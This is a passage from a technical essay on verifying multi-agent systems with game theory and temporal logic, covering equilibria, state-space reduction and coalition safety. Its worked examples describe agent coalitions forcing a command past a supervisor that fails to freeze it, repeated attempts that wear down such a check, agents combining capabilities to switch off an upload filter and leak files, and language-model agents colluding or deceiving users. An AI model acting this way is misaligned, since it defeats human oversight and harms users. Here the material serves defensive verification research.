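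Without a signal, making the payoffs equal lowers them much more than with one. In the fairest Nash equilibrium, car 1 always yields, car 2 yields with probability 0.864 and car 3 with probability 0.985. The payoffs are about (−9.25, −9.93, −9.32), which are nearly equal because all three cars yield with probability 0.85. Cars 2 and 3 collide with probability 0.136 · 0.015, or about 0.2%. "No accident" is therefore true in some equilibria of this game but not in all of them, and the fairness criterion selected one in which accidents can happen.

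### What equilibria added in the ALOHA study

In the zero-sum checks on ALOHA, one side sends only to interfere with the other. For the equilibrium analysis, Kwiatkowska and colleagues assumed that every user wants to minimise its own expected sending time.

In the welfare-optimal equilibrium, the users take turns. One user sends first, and a user whose packet fails lets all the others try before it tries again. No user gains by sending at the same time as another, because a collision makes a long wait more likely. Expected time is shortest for the first user and longest for the last.

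The tool computed the fairest Nash equilibrium only for two users. In it, both users decide at random whether to send or wait, so their packets sometimes collide. In the fairest correlated equilibrium, a shared signal picks the next sender. The signal gives all users equal chances at first and later favours those with low backoff counters, because they have had fewer opportunities to send. All users then have the same expected time, and the total is within 2% of the total in the welfare-optimal equilibrium.

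Correlated equilibria were also faster to compute. For one model with four users, computing the welfare-optimal Nash equilibrium took 17 minutes, while the correlated one took 59 seconds. With five users and 1.8 million states, computing the correlated equilibrium took 82 minutes, but the search for the fairest equilibrium did not finish in two hours.

The 2018 study put the limit for Nash equilibria at tens of thousands of states in two hours for models where agents, unlike the users in ALOHA, have a choice in almost every state. This is about a tenth of the limit for zero-sum properties. The method also excludes games where the players could postpone the outcome forever, such as the snowball game. For properties without a step limit, value iteration again gives no bound on the error.

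### Trained agents and equilibrium

Trained agents may not play an equilibrium. The two sellers in the pricing game each charge High with probability 0.9 in the first round and after a round of joint High prices, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. In the long run, about 17% of rounds follow joint High prices. A seller's expected payoff is 5.70 after joint High prices and 3.60 after any other prices, for a long-run average of about 3.97. A seller that always charged High against the same rival would average 4.33. Either seller could therefore gain about 0.37 per round by changing its policy, so the pair is not an equilibrium, and a theorem about all equilibria of the game would not cover it.

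If the agents' policies are frozen and available, testing whether they form an equilibrium is much easier than searching for an equilibrium. Brice and colleagues study this test for agents that take turns and follow deterministic strategies with finite memory. Their algorithm tracks two paths at once, one where every agent follows its given strategy and one where a single agent deviates, and looks for a pair in which the deviating agent gets a higher payoff on the second path. This takes polynomial time for four of the five kinds of payoff they consider, including mean payoff.

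Someone who has all the frozen policies can also check φ on them without assuming the agents are rational. The equilibrium test shows whether any agent could get a higher reward with another policy. If one could, its owner has a reason to retrain it, and the result for φ may soon be out of date.

Rational verification is more useful when the other agents' policies are unknown. One can then fix one's own agent's policy and check whether φ holds for every rational response of the others. Brice and colleagues show that this problem is coNP-complete for mean-payoff goals. There has been little work of this kind on language models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that no earlier work is known to use formal multi-agent verification to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. Its system checks individual messages while the agents run, which takes less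 computation but proves nothing about the full range of possible behaviour.

The result also depends on the goals in the model. In the approval game, changing only the goal of *s* changes whether any equilibrium leads to execution. Using the training reward as a trained agent's goal may be wrong, because the agent may have learned to pursue something else that earned similar rewards. Anyone unsure about the goals would have to repeat the check for every plausible combination.

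Even rational agents with known goals may settle on a different equilibrium from the one the tool reports. The 2018 study includes a stag hunt between one player and a coalition of two, in which cooperating yields a high payoff only if the others cooperate too. The payoffs are 6 for the player and 9 for the coalition if everyone cooperates, and 2 and 4 if no one does. Both outcomes are equilibria. PRISM-games reports only the first under the welfare criterion, but agents that learned early not to rely on each other could remain in the second.

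In games with several rounds, PRISM-games also makes this selection separately in every state. It assumes that after any deviation the agents play the best equilibrium available from the resulting state. It can therefore miss cooperation that relies on the threat of a worse equilibrium, and collusive pricing often relies on such threats.

A-Nash addresses the selection problem well, because if φ holds in every equilibrium, it does not matter which one the agents select. It is clearly the better question for safety properties, but it assumes that all agents play strategies from the same equilibrium. Suppose that the three cars come from different manufacturers. Cars 1 and 3 learned to go because car 2 yielded in their training, while car 2 learned to go because the others yielded. Each car's strategy belongs to an accident-free equilibrium, but all three go and the payoffs are (−1000, −1000,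 −100).

The answer also depends on which strategies the analysis allows. If the cars cannot randomise, the intersection has exactly two Nash equilibria, and neither involves an accident, so A-Nash is true for "no accident". If they can randomise, A-Nash is false because an accident can happen in the fairest Nash equilibrium. EVE would consider only deterministic strategies, while PRISM-games allows randomising but does not offer A-Nash.

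Training usually stops near an equilibrium at best. Suppose causing harm lowers an agent's payoff by 0.01 per round compared with its best alternative. No exact equilibrium of a single round then includes the harm, but a policy within 0.01 of optimal could cause it every round. To cover such policies, the property would have to hold in all approximate equilibria, with a tolerance at least as large as the most any agent could still gain by changing its policy alone. Even then, the result would cover only deviations by one agent at a time, and a group might still gain by deviating together.

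## State explosion and the methods that reduce it

ATL model checkers, PRISM-games and EVE all work through the states of a model, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. This is called state explosion. If each state of the pricing game records what everyone charged recently, the game has more states when sellers can choose among 15 prices instead of two. If each drone in a fleet has 400 possible positions, 9 velocities and 128 messages it may have just sent, there are 460,800 combinations per drone.

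| System | Calculation | States |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sellers, one round of memory | 15² | 225 |
| 5 sellers, one round of memory | 15⁵ | 759,375 |
| 5 sellers, two rounds of memory | 15¹⁰ | about 5.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 drones | 460,800⁵ | about 2 × 10²⁸ |

At one bit per state, a set of states in the third system takes up about 72 gigabytes, which a large server can hold, but no computer could store such a set for the drones. A language-model agent that reads the last 1,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, has even more states, up to 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found no approach that is sound, complete and scalable while also keeping specifications true to their meaning and agents useful.

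The number of joint actions grows in the same way. Five sellers have 759,375 joint actions in every state, so even the model with one round of memory has about 5.8 × 10¹¹ transitions. A zero-sum check of two sellers against the other three requires solving a 225 × 3,375 matrix game in each state.

The number of strategies grows even faster. In the market with 225 states, one seller has 15²²⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁶⁴, deterministic memoryless strategies, and a coalition of both sellers has the square of that. The backward search for full information never lists whole strategies, but it does not work when strategies must be uniform. *Asynchronous Agents with Perfect Recall* (Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024) describes the strategy space as at least exponential on top of the state explosion.

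Exact verification can be slow even for small models. In *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, Kurpiewski (2025) examined the last few tricks of a bridge hand and asked whether the declarer, who cannot see the opponents' cards, has a winning strategy. For one deal with only 346 states, an exact check with the model checker MCMAS took 2.42 hours. On most random deals of the same size, it had not finished after two days.

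### Symbolic representation

A symbolic model checker stores a set of states as a logical function instead of a list. Four bits can encode one of 15 prices, so 20 bits describe a state of the market with five sellers and one round of memory. The set of states in which sellers 1 and 2 charged the same price has 50,625 members, but its function only compares four pairs of bits.

The usual data structure is a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit at a time and stores identical parts only once. Its size depends heavily on the order of the tests. A diagram that compares the two prices one pair of bits at a time needs a few nodes per pair, but one that tests all the bits of one price first needs a separate branch for each of that price's 15 values.

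The model checker calculates Pre by combining functions that represent whole sets of states. This changes only how it stores the sets, so the method is exact and preserves the truth value of every formula. In tests of ATL\*AS, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli found that it significantly outperformed listing every state.

The gain depends on how regular the sets are. Protocols written by people tend to produce sets with short descriptions, but most sets of states have no short description. The states in which a neural network charges a high price may be too scattered for any small diagram to represent.

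### Merging states

Abstraction merges states that differ only in details that seem irrelevant. The standard rule keeps every transition that any of the merged states has, so the merged model contains every path of the original and perhaps others. If G ¬*harm* holds on all paths of the merged model, it also holds on all paths of the original.

This reasoning fails for statements about what a coalition can force. Suppose the supervisor's freeze button in the approval game runs on a battery that is either charged or flat for the whole run. If the battery is flat, *s* cannot freeze the system, so *a* and *b* can force execution by approving twice.

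Suppose the states that differ only in the battery are merged. The merged *armed* state keeps the freeze transition because the charged version has it. In the merged model, *s* can always prevent execution, and *a* and *b* cannot force it. Both results are false if the battery is flat. The extra transition gives *s* too much power, which hides the fact that *a* and *b* can force execution in that case. Extra paths can only make it harder for a formula to hold on all paths, but an extra option helps whichever agent has it.

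A sound abstraction therefore treats the two sides differently:

- In the upper approximation of C's power, C can do whatever it could do in at least one of the merged states, and its opponents can do only what they could do in all of them.
- In the lower approximation, C can do only what it could do in all of the merged states, and its opponents can do whatever they could do in at least one.

If C can force the outcome in the lower approximation, it can force it in the original system. If C cannot force it in the upper approximation, it cannot force it in the original system either. Otherwise the result is "unknown", and some merged states must be split again. When states that differ only in the battery are merged, *a* and *b* succeed in the upper approximation but fail in the lower one, so the result is "unknown". Proving that a coalition cannot cause harm requires only the upper approximation.

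A check can also return "unknown" without any merging, for example if the model checker looks only a few steps ahead or monitors a run that has not ended. In *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) define a version of ATL\* for any number of truth values, provided they form a type of order called a distributive lattice. The values could include "inconsistent" for facts on which two databases disagree, or grades of pollution from "not at all" to "highly". They translate each check into ordinary checks with two truth values, so existing tools still work, and the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of values.

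Kurpiewski tested upper and lower abstractions on bridge, where players often ignore the differences between low cards. The table shows the lower abstraction for one deal with six cards per player and six ranks per suit:

| Groups of ranks kept apart | States | Time to build | Time to check | Can the declarer win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,420,924 | 12 minutes | 2 seconds | unknown |
| 4 | 6,925,594 | 15 minutes | 11 seconds | yes |
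| 5 | 13,977,070 | 19 minutes | 25 seconds | yes |
| 6 (no abstraction) | 70,094,091 | 63 minutes | 11 minutes | yes |

With four groups, the check is about 60 times faster than without abstraction, but the total time falls only from 74 minutes to 15 because building the model takes most of it. Merging slightly too much also makes the check inconclusive. For random deals from a full deck with six groups, the two abstractions settled 65% to 80% of cases when players held up to four cards, but only 20% when players held five.

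### Approximating the strategies

Another method keeps all the states and bounds what agents with limited information can achieve. The full-information check gives an upper bound, since agents who cannot win when they see everything cannot win when they see less. A lower bound comes from a search that adds a group of states the agents cannot tell apart to the winning set only if one plan works from every state in the group.

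Kurpiewski's two bounds together took about a thousandth of a second on the bridge deals with 346 states, where the exact check took hours or days. The bounds agreed on every deal tested. In a harder version with an absent-minded declarer, they agreed on 80% of deals with about 53,000 states.

For agents with perfect recall and limited information, no algorithm can decide every case, so any general method must approximate. In *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone (2021) look for parts of the model in which a part of the formula is decidable and then combine the results. Gurov and colleagues instead expand the model to include what the agents know and search it for memoryless strategies. If the search finds a winning strategy, the agents also have one in the original system, but a failed search is inconclusive.

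### Partial-order reduction

If ten drones each record a sensor reading at their own pace, the recordings can happen in more than 3.6 million orders, which together pass through 1,024 states. The order does not affect whether a formula about collisions is true. Partial-order reduction therefore keeps one order, which passes through only 11 states, and never builds the other states.

At each state, the algorithm explores only some of the possible events. Jamroga, Penczek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Partial Order Reductions for Strategic Ability*, use three conditions to decide which events it may leave for later:

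- Until one of the chosen events has happened, no event that depends on them can happen.
- If the algorithm leaves any event for later, the chosen events must not involve the coalition's members or change any proposition in the formula.
- Every loop in the reduced model contains a state where the algorithm explores all events, so it cannot postpone an event forever.

The conditions for the reduction are essentially those for linear temporal logic, so the team could use Spin, an existing model checker. For a controller that lets trains into a tunnel, the full model grows exponentially with the number of trains, while the reduced model grows only linearly. The reduction was smaller for a voting system with seven voters, where it removed 62% of the states.

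The method preserves the truth of ATL\* formulas that don't use "next" or place one coalition operator inside another. This excludes the property that the supervisor can still stop a command whenever it is armed. The result originally applied to memoryless agents with limited information, and Gurov and colleagues later extended it to agents with perfect recall. *STV+Reductions* (2023) describes a version of the model checker STV that includes the method.

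The reduction can fail for agents with full information, even though they are usually easier to verify. Suppose agent 1 follows the rule "act only if agent 2 has not moved yet". Then agent 1 can act before agent 2 but never after it, so the two orders are no longer interchangeable. An agent that sees only its own state cannot follow this rule. For a controller that sees everything, Jamroga and colleagues give a formula that is true in the full train model but false in the reduced one.

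The savings come from removing alternative orderings of actions that agents take independently at different times. When all sellers set their prices at the same moment, there are no such orderings to remove.

### Identical agents in any number

If all five sellers are interchangeable, the model can record only how many charged each price. This reduces the 759,375 states to 11,628. A formula about a coalition breaks some of this symmetry, because the model must distinguish members from non-members. For a coalition of two sellers that share all their information, 81,600 states remain.

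Parameterised verification covers systems with any number of agents. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) defines a class of systems that have a cutoff, which is a number of agents at which one check settles the result for all larger systems. The general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can find a cutoff for every system.

Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extend the approach to agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network and choose actions by programmed rules. All agents are copies of one template. If a formula concerns *m* agents, the model includes those *m* individually and replaces all others with a single "zero-one agent". This agent's state records which of the template's possible states are occupied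 by at least one agent.

The method handles formulas about the next *k* steps. A formula that requires something on all paths holds for every number of agents if and only if it holds in two models, one with the *m* agents alone and one that adds the zero-one agent. For a formula that requires something on only some path, the method looks for the smallest ordinary system that can imitate the abstract one for *k* steps, then checks every system from *m* agents up to that size.

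The test case is a colony that needs guarding. An agent loses two health points when it guards and regains one when it rests while another agent guards. If nobody guards, every agent loses three. The team trained a small network on colonies of four and checked whether at least two agents can survive for *k* steps. A colony of two is enough for two steps, but three, four or five steps require a colony of at least three.

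For four steps, checking the three-agent colony took 0.52 seconds and gave the answer for all larger colonies. A direct check of six agents did not finish within an hour. However, checking the model with the zero-one agent can also be slow. One check of a property on all paths took 37 minutes, and others ran out of time.

The zero-one agent works only if an action's effect does not depend on how many agents take it. This rules out the approval game, where one approval does nothing and two have an effect, and a market where each extra low-price seller takes customers from the others. The formulas also concern possible paths rather than what coalitions can force. Kouvaros and Lomuscio published a parameterised method for ATL in 2016, but it does not cover agents with neural networks, and Kouvaros and colleagues leave combining the two to future work.

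### Bounded horizons

Limiting verification to *k* steps ahead keeps the problem finite even if the agents' states are real numbers. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) translates a bounded version of ATL into constraints for an optimisation solver. Kouvaros and colleagues note that verification without a bound is undecidable for such systems.

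A bounded check is exact for formulas with a step limit, but only some of its results carry over to other formulas. A check of *k* steps can prove that a coalition can force harm, but a coalition that cannot do so within *k* steps might still succeed later. For "always" formulas, the check can refute them but usually cannot prove them.

Verification time rises steeply with the horizon. In the colony with two agents, the check took 0.09 seconds for two steps and 61 seconds for five. A five-step check may be enough to rule out an imminent crash between drones, but it is too short to show much about sellers who punish an undercut with ten rounds of low prices.

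A bounded search can sometimes prove that a property holds for all time, for example by finding an invariant. This is a set of states that contains the initial state, contains no harmful state, and that the system cannot leave. A coalition can prevent harm if its members can always keep the system inside a set that meets the first two conditions.

### Splitting a system into parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building a model of the whole system. The verifier checks each part under a simple assumption about the others, then checks that the others satisfy that assumption.

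Suppose each of the five drones has its own block of airspace. For each drone, we check whether it has a strategy to stay in its block as long as no other drone has entered that block. Recording whether another drone has entered takes one extra bit, so each check has at most 921,600 states. These five checks replace a single check with 2 × 10²⁸ states. If all five succeed, the drones as a coalition can avoid collisions forever.

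The argument is valid even though each drone relies on the others, because no drone can be the first to leave its block. The same pattern fails for "eventually" goals. If two drones each guarantee to land provided the other lands at some point, both can keep their guarantees by never landing.

*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) proposes two assume-guarantee schemes for ATL with limited information, since earlier rules for ATL had assumed full information. *STV+AGR* (2022) presents a tool for assume-guarantee verification.

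A successful check is more informative about a coalition than a failed one. If each drone has a strategy that works under the assumptions, these strategies can be combined into one for the whole fleet. If one drone has no such strategy, the fleet might still avoid collisions by coordinating in a way that the assumptions rule out. A failed check therefore does not prove that a coalition cannot do something harmful. One can instead use the method to build a defence for the agents outside the coalition.

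Splitting a system saves more when its parts affect each other less. Drones in separate blocks need only one bit of information about the rest of the fleet. In a market, every seller's profit depends on every other seller's price, so a useful assumption may have to describe the rivals' pricing almost completely.

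## Coalition safety

"This group of agents cannot cause harm" can mean at least four things. Let C be the group and *harm* the outcome to avoid. From weakest to strongest, the readings are:

1. Harm is *unforceable* if C has no strategy that guarantees it, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *harm* is false.
2. Harm is *preventable* if the other agents have a joint strategy that rules it out whatever C does. If D is the set of all agents outside C, this is ⟨⟨D⟩⟩G ¬*harm*.
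3. Harm is *prevented* if the frozen policies that the other agents actually follow rule it out whatever C does. To check this, one builds those policies into the model and tests whether any remaining path leads to harm.
4. Harm is *impossible* if nothing that any agent does can lead to it, which is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬*harm*.

Each reading implies the ones before it. For example, if the outsiders' policies prevent harm, then harm is preventable, because those policies are a strategy that prevents it. The reverse implications do not hold. In matching pennies, for example, player 1 cannot force a match, but player 2 cannot prevent one either.

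The other readings give different results in the approval game. Let C = {*a*, *b*}, and suppose that the supervisor *s* has learned a policy that never freezes anything, which could happen if it rarely met an armed command in training.

| Execution is ... | True for {*a*, *b*}? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| unforceable | yes | *s* could freeze the system |
| preventable | yes | *s* can freeze whenever a command is armed |
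| prevented | no | *s* never freezes, so *a* and *b* only have to approve twice |
| impossible | no | some joint actions lead to *executed* |

Retraining *s* to freeze every armed command would prevent execution but not make it impossible. Making it impossible would require removing the command, which is not a solution if the command has legitimate uses.

Designers should check that harm is preventable before they train anything, because if no policy can stop the harm, training cannot produce a supervisor that does. For a system about to be deployed, "prevented" is the more useful reading. Like the upper bound for seller 1 in the pricing game, the result still holds after C's members are retrained, but it is no longer guaranteed once an outsider's policy changes. It also holds if the members communicate through hidden channels, provided the channels do not otherwise change the game. Of the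 readings that depend on C, it is the easiest to check, because the outsiders' policies are fixed and C is the only player left.

A supervisor that freezes everything prevents harm but also useful work. ATL can confirm separately that *s* can rule out harm and that all agents together can finish a task, but *s* might need a different strategy for each. *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (Enqvist and Goranko, 2022) introduces an operator for such cases. It assigns a goal to each coalition and is true if one choice of strategies for all agents serves every goal at once. Each coalition's part of the choice must guarantee its goal even if everyone else deviates. One could assign G ¬*harm* to {*s*} and F *done* to the set of all agents.

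### Repeated attempts

Now suppose the supervisor freezes an armed command with probability 0.9, and an operator returns the system to *idle* after each freeze. If *a* and *b* approve twice in a row, they succeed with probability 0.1. If they fail, they can try again, so the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.65 for ten attempts.

| Probability of a freeze | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
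|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.65 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.63 | over 0.999 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.095 |

If a supervisor misses a fixed share of commands, however small, the probability of success over unlimited attempts is 1. In the original game, *frozen* is permanent, so the same policy with a 0.9 freeze rate would limit the total risk to 0.1. Leaving the operator's reset out of the model would therefore give a risk of 0.1 instead of the correct value of 1.

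A safety claim for a system like this needs a limit on the number of attempts or on the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability at most δ, whatever happened before, then the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is at most *n*δ. A supervisor that misses no more than one command in 100,000 therefore keeps the risk below 1% over 1,000 attempts. Another option is to make the system stay frozen after the third freeze. Even the supervisor with a 0.9 freeze rate then limits the total risk to 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27.

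Chance also brings "unforceable" and "preventable" closer together, because the other agents can hold the probability of harm arbitrarily close to the value of the game. The two can still differ for goals that must hold with probability 1. Stan, Najib and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games* that there may be no winning strategy for either side when strategies have finite memory. Trained policies have finite memory, so it is worth checking both whether the coalition can force harm and whether the other agents can prevent it.

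### Which coalitions to check

Adding members to a coalition never removes an ability. If C can force harm, so can any coalition that contains C, because C's members can follow the same plan whatever the new members do. *Beyond Ability* (2026) derives this from superadditivity, which means that if one group can force the next state into a set X, and a second group that shares no members with it can force the next state into a set Y, then together they can force it into both X and Y. Letting Y be the set of all states shows that the larger coalition can still force X.

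It is therefore enough to check coalitions of exactly *k* agents to show that no coalition of up to *k* can force harm. The same is true of "preventable", because a larger coalition leaves fewer agents to defend, and of "prevented", because agents who join a coalition can keep following their frozen policies.

Limited information creates an exception, because a coalition's plan usually has to work from every state that any member considers possible. Suppose a burglar can rob a house because he knows the alarm is off. If an accomplice who doesn't know this joins him, their plan must also work with the alarm on, so the pair lacks an ability that the burglar has alone. This problem doesn't arise if members are assumed to pool their observations.

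The rule saves little work if coalitions are small compared with the number of agents. Among 1,000 agents there are

1,000 · 999 · 998 / 6 = 166,167,000

coalitions of three. Skipping the single agents and pairs avoids only 500,500 further checks, or 0.3% of the total. At one second per check, the coalitions of three would take more than five years.

Checking only single agents and pairs would be much faster, but it can miss every dangerous coalition. Suppose 1,000 agents can approve commands, a command needs three approvals to advance, and the supervisor never freezes. If every agent's frozen policy is to wait, no single agent or pair can get a command executed, so all 500,500 checks pass even though any three agents together could get one executed.

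*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) studies this problem for agents that combine tools and other capabilities. Its model consists of rules such as "whoever has *u* and *v* can also obtain *f*". An algorithm starts from the capabilities a coalition has and applies the rules until nothing new appears. If *f* is forbidden, an agent with only *u* and an agent with only *v* are each safe, but together they are unsafe because they can obtain *f*. If the rule needs three capabilities and three agents have one each, every pair is safe too. For example, leaking confidential files could require one agent that can read them, another that can switch off the upload filter, and a third that can upload files.

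Spera acknowledges that computer security researchers have studied the basic phenomenon for decades. The practical contribution is a criterion for identifying unsafe coalitions. A coalition is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. Such a set leads to something forbidden, but would not if any one capability were missing. If there are few minimal unsafe sets, one can look for the agents that have the capabilities in them instead of checking millions of coalitions. However, deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, so finding them all may be hard.

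Of 900 task records from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests joint requirements are common in ordinary work, but it does not measure how often they lead to harm. The model also has no opponents, so it covers only what a coalition could obtain if nobody interfered.

If the agents are interchangeable, only the size of a coalition matters, so the verifier also need not list every coalition. *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (2019) presents a logic for this case, in which a formula can state that *n* controllable agents can ensure a goal against at most *m* others. One check could then replace separate checks of all 166 million coalitions.

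The other shortcut is to verify a defence. In the approval game, ⟨⟨*s*⟩⟩G ¬*executed* is true, so *s* alone can stop a coalition of any size that does not include *s*. Similarly, if the supervisor's frozen policy prevents execution when all other agents are free to do anything, it prevents execution by any group of them. This is probably the most practical approach for large systems, but it relies entirely on one agent, and the proof gives no assurance of safety if *s* itself might join a coalition.

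### Whether a group has a reason to deviate

None of these checks takes the agents' goals into account. Nash equilibrium does, but it covers only deviations by a single agent. The core extends this to deviations by groups. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) defines the core for agents whose goals are temporal logic formulas.

A strategy profile gives every agent a strategy. Agents that achieve their goals under the profile are winners, and the rest are losers. A coalition has a beneficial deviation if all its members are losers and it has a joint strategy with which they all achieve their goals, whatever the other agents do. The core is the set of profiles from which no coalition has a beneficial deviation.

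Suppose all four agents in the approval game want the command executed. Waiting forever is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is not in the core, since {*a*, *b*, *s*} can force execution and all three would gain. Every profile in the core therefore leads to execution. If *s* instead wants to avoid execution, no profile in the core leads to it, because *s* can prevent it by freezing the system.

A strong Nash equilibrium also rules out joint deviations, but it assumes that agents outside the deviating group keep their strategies. Gutierrez and colleagues consider this implausible when agents can cooperate, since those outside the group would respond to the deviation. The assumption does hold for agents with frozen policies, which do not respond.

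Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* want execution but currently wait, while the supervisor *s* does not want execution but has a policy that never freezes anything. This profile is in the core, because a deviation by *a* and *b* would have to succeed even if *s* started to freeze. It is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because *a* and *b* can achieve execution under the supervisor's current policy. Every strong Nash equilibrium is in the core, so strong Nash equilibrium is the stricter test, and the more suitable one when policies are fixed.

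ATL\* cannot express Nash equilibrium, but it can express the core. Let Ag be the set of all agents and ψᵢ the goal of agent *i*. Some profile in the core satisfies a property φ if and only if this formula is true in the initial state:

⋁_W [ ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩(φ ∧ ⋀_{i∈W} ψᵢ ∧ ⋀_{j∉W} ¬ψⱼ) ∧ ⋀_L ¬⟨⟨L⟩⟩ ⋀_{j∈L} ψⱼ ]

Here W ranges over all possible sets of winners, and L over all non-empty sets of losers. The first part requires a path on which φ holds and exactly the agents in W achieve their goals. The second part requires that no group of losers can force all its members' goals. The operator ⟨⟨L⟩⟩ releases the agents outside L from their strategies, as the definition of the core requires.

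As with Nash equilibria, we can check whether φ holds for some profile in the core (E-Core) or for every profile in it (A-Core). Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete for two or more agents, the same class as for Nash equilibria. Testing whether a given profile is in the core is just as hard. If the coalition and its new strategies are also given, testing whether they form a beneficial deviation is only PSPACE-complete, because the fixed strategies can be built into the model.

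With temporal goals, the core is never empty. From any starting profile, a coalition with a beneficial deviation can deviate and keep its new strategies from then on. Its members then achieve their goals whatever anyone else does, so any later deviation must come from other agents. The process therefore ends after at most as many steps as there are agents. Unlike A-Nash, A-Core cannot be true merely because there is no profile to check.

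With average payoffs, this guarantee disappears. Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games*, give an example with three agents, in which certain pairs can force certain outcomes:

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Pair that gains by forcing another outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 and 3 force B |
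| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 3 force C |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 2 force A |

Some pair always has a reason to deviate, so the core is empty. Deciding whether the core has a member is also harder than deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists. The first problem is Σ₃ᵖ-complete, which involves three alternating quantifiers, while the second is NP-complete. Stan and colleagues prove that E-Core and A-Core are undecidable for agents that communicate over unreliable channels of unlimited capacity, if the agents' goals are temporal formulas that must hold with probability 1. Both problems become decidable if each agent only wants to reach or avoid certain states.

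The example also shows why verifying incentives requires checking more coalitions than verifying abilities. Agents 2 and 3 gain by moving from A to B, but the coalition of all three does not, because agent 1 would lose. Adding a member can remove a group's reason to deviate, so checking only the largest coalitions is not enough.

### Why lack of incentive is weaker than lack of ability

A group with no reason to cause harm may still be able to cause it. If its members' goals change, or if the modeller was wrong about them, a proof that the group has no incentive to cause harm no longer applies. A proof that the group is unable to cause harm still holds, because it does not depend on the members' goals.

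The definition of the core also leaves out agents who would lose nothing by helping. Suppose *a* and *b* want execution, while *c* and *s* are indifferent and count as winners whatever happens. If everyone waits, the profile is in the core, because only *a* and *b* are losers and they cannot force execution without *s*, even though *s* would lose nothing by standing aside. A supervisor whose training gave it no preference about the harm might be in this position.

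Finally, a stable profile can be harmful. The core depends only on the agents' goals, so it does not protect people who are not players. In the pricing game, for example, the core includes joint High prices but not joint Low prices.

### Coalitions of language models

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, April 2026) reported how often language models form stable groups. It used six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. The agents had to form groups to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic.

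In each round, every agent compared its current group with the alternatives, and at most one agent moved. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues called a division into groups stable if no single agent said it would prefer to join another group or work alone. They ran 400 episodes in each of six conditions, 2,400 in total:

| Method of choosing groups | Stable episodes |
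|---|---|
| random assignment | 28.3% |
| asking for a preference directly | 41.8% |
| each agent joins the group with the highest immediate value | 52.1% |
| asking for step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% |
| guided comparison of skills, value and coordination costs | 73.2% |

The guided prompt made the agents' answers more consistent. When asked the same question again, they gave the same answer 86% of the time, compared with 64% when asked directly. With the guided prompt, stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

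It is less clear whether the agents chose well. The paper defines a group's value as the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination penalty that grows with its size, and divides the result equally among the members. By this formula, each of the six agents would get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, but at most about 0.19 in any pair and even less in a larger group. The only stable division would therefore be for all six to work alone, yet the average group had 2.1 members. The stability rates reflect the agents' stated preferences, which often differed from the choices that would have given them the largest shares under the formula.

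The rates are not evidence of coalition safety on any of the four readings. The experiment included no harmful outcome and never tested which outcomes a group could force. It checked only whether single agents preferred to move, so a group might still have had a reason to leave together. Even a rate of 100% would not be reassuring, because a group that works together to deceive its users can be stable. Guo and colleagues warn that the ability to form coalitions could enable collusion.

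## Non-collusion

Sellers collude if they keep prices above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In explicit collusion, firms agree on prices. In tacit collusion, each firm keeps its price high without an agreement because it recognises that its profit depends on what the others do. Algorithmic collusion is tacit collusion by learning algorithms that nobody programmed to collude. It may already be happening. Bichler and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins in local markets with two stations rose by 28% after both adopted pricing software.

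US courts generally require an express agreement, so tacit collusion alone is not illegal (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*). Learning algorithms may never communicate, so a verifier needs a definition based on their policies or prices rather than on an agreement.

### Ability and equilibrium

No market of this kind satisfies a definition of non-collusion that requires the sellers to be unable to keep prices high (¬⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩F G *high* in ATL\*), because the sellers set the prices and can set them high.

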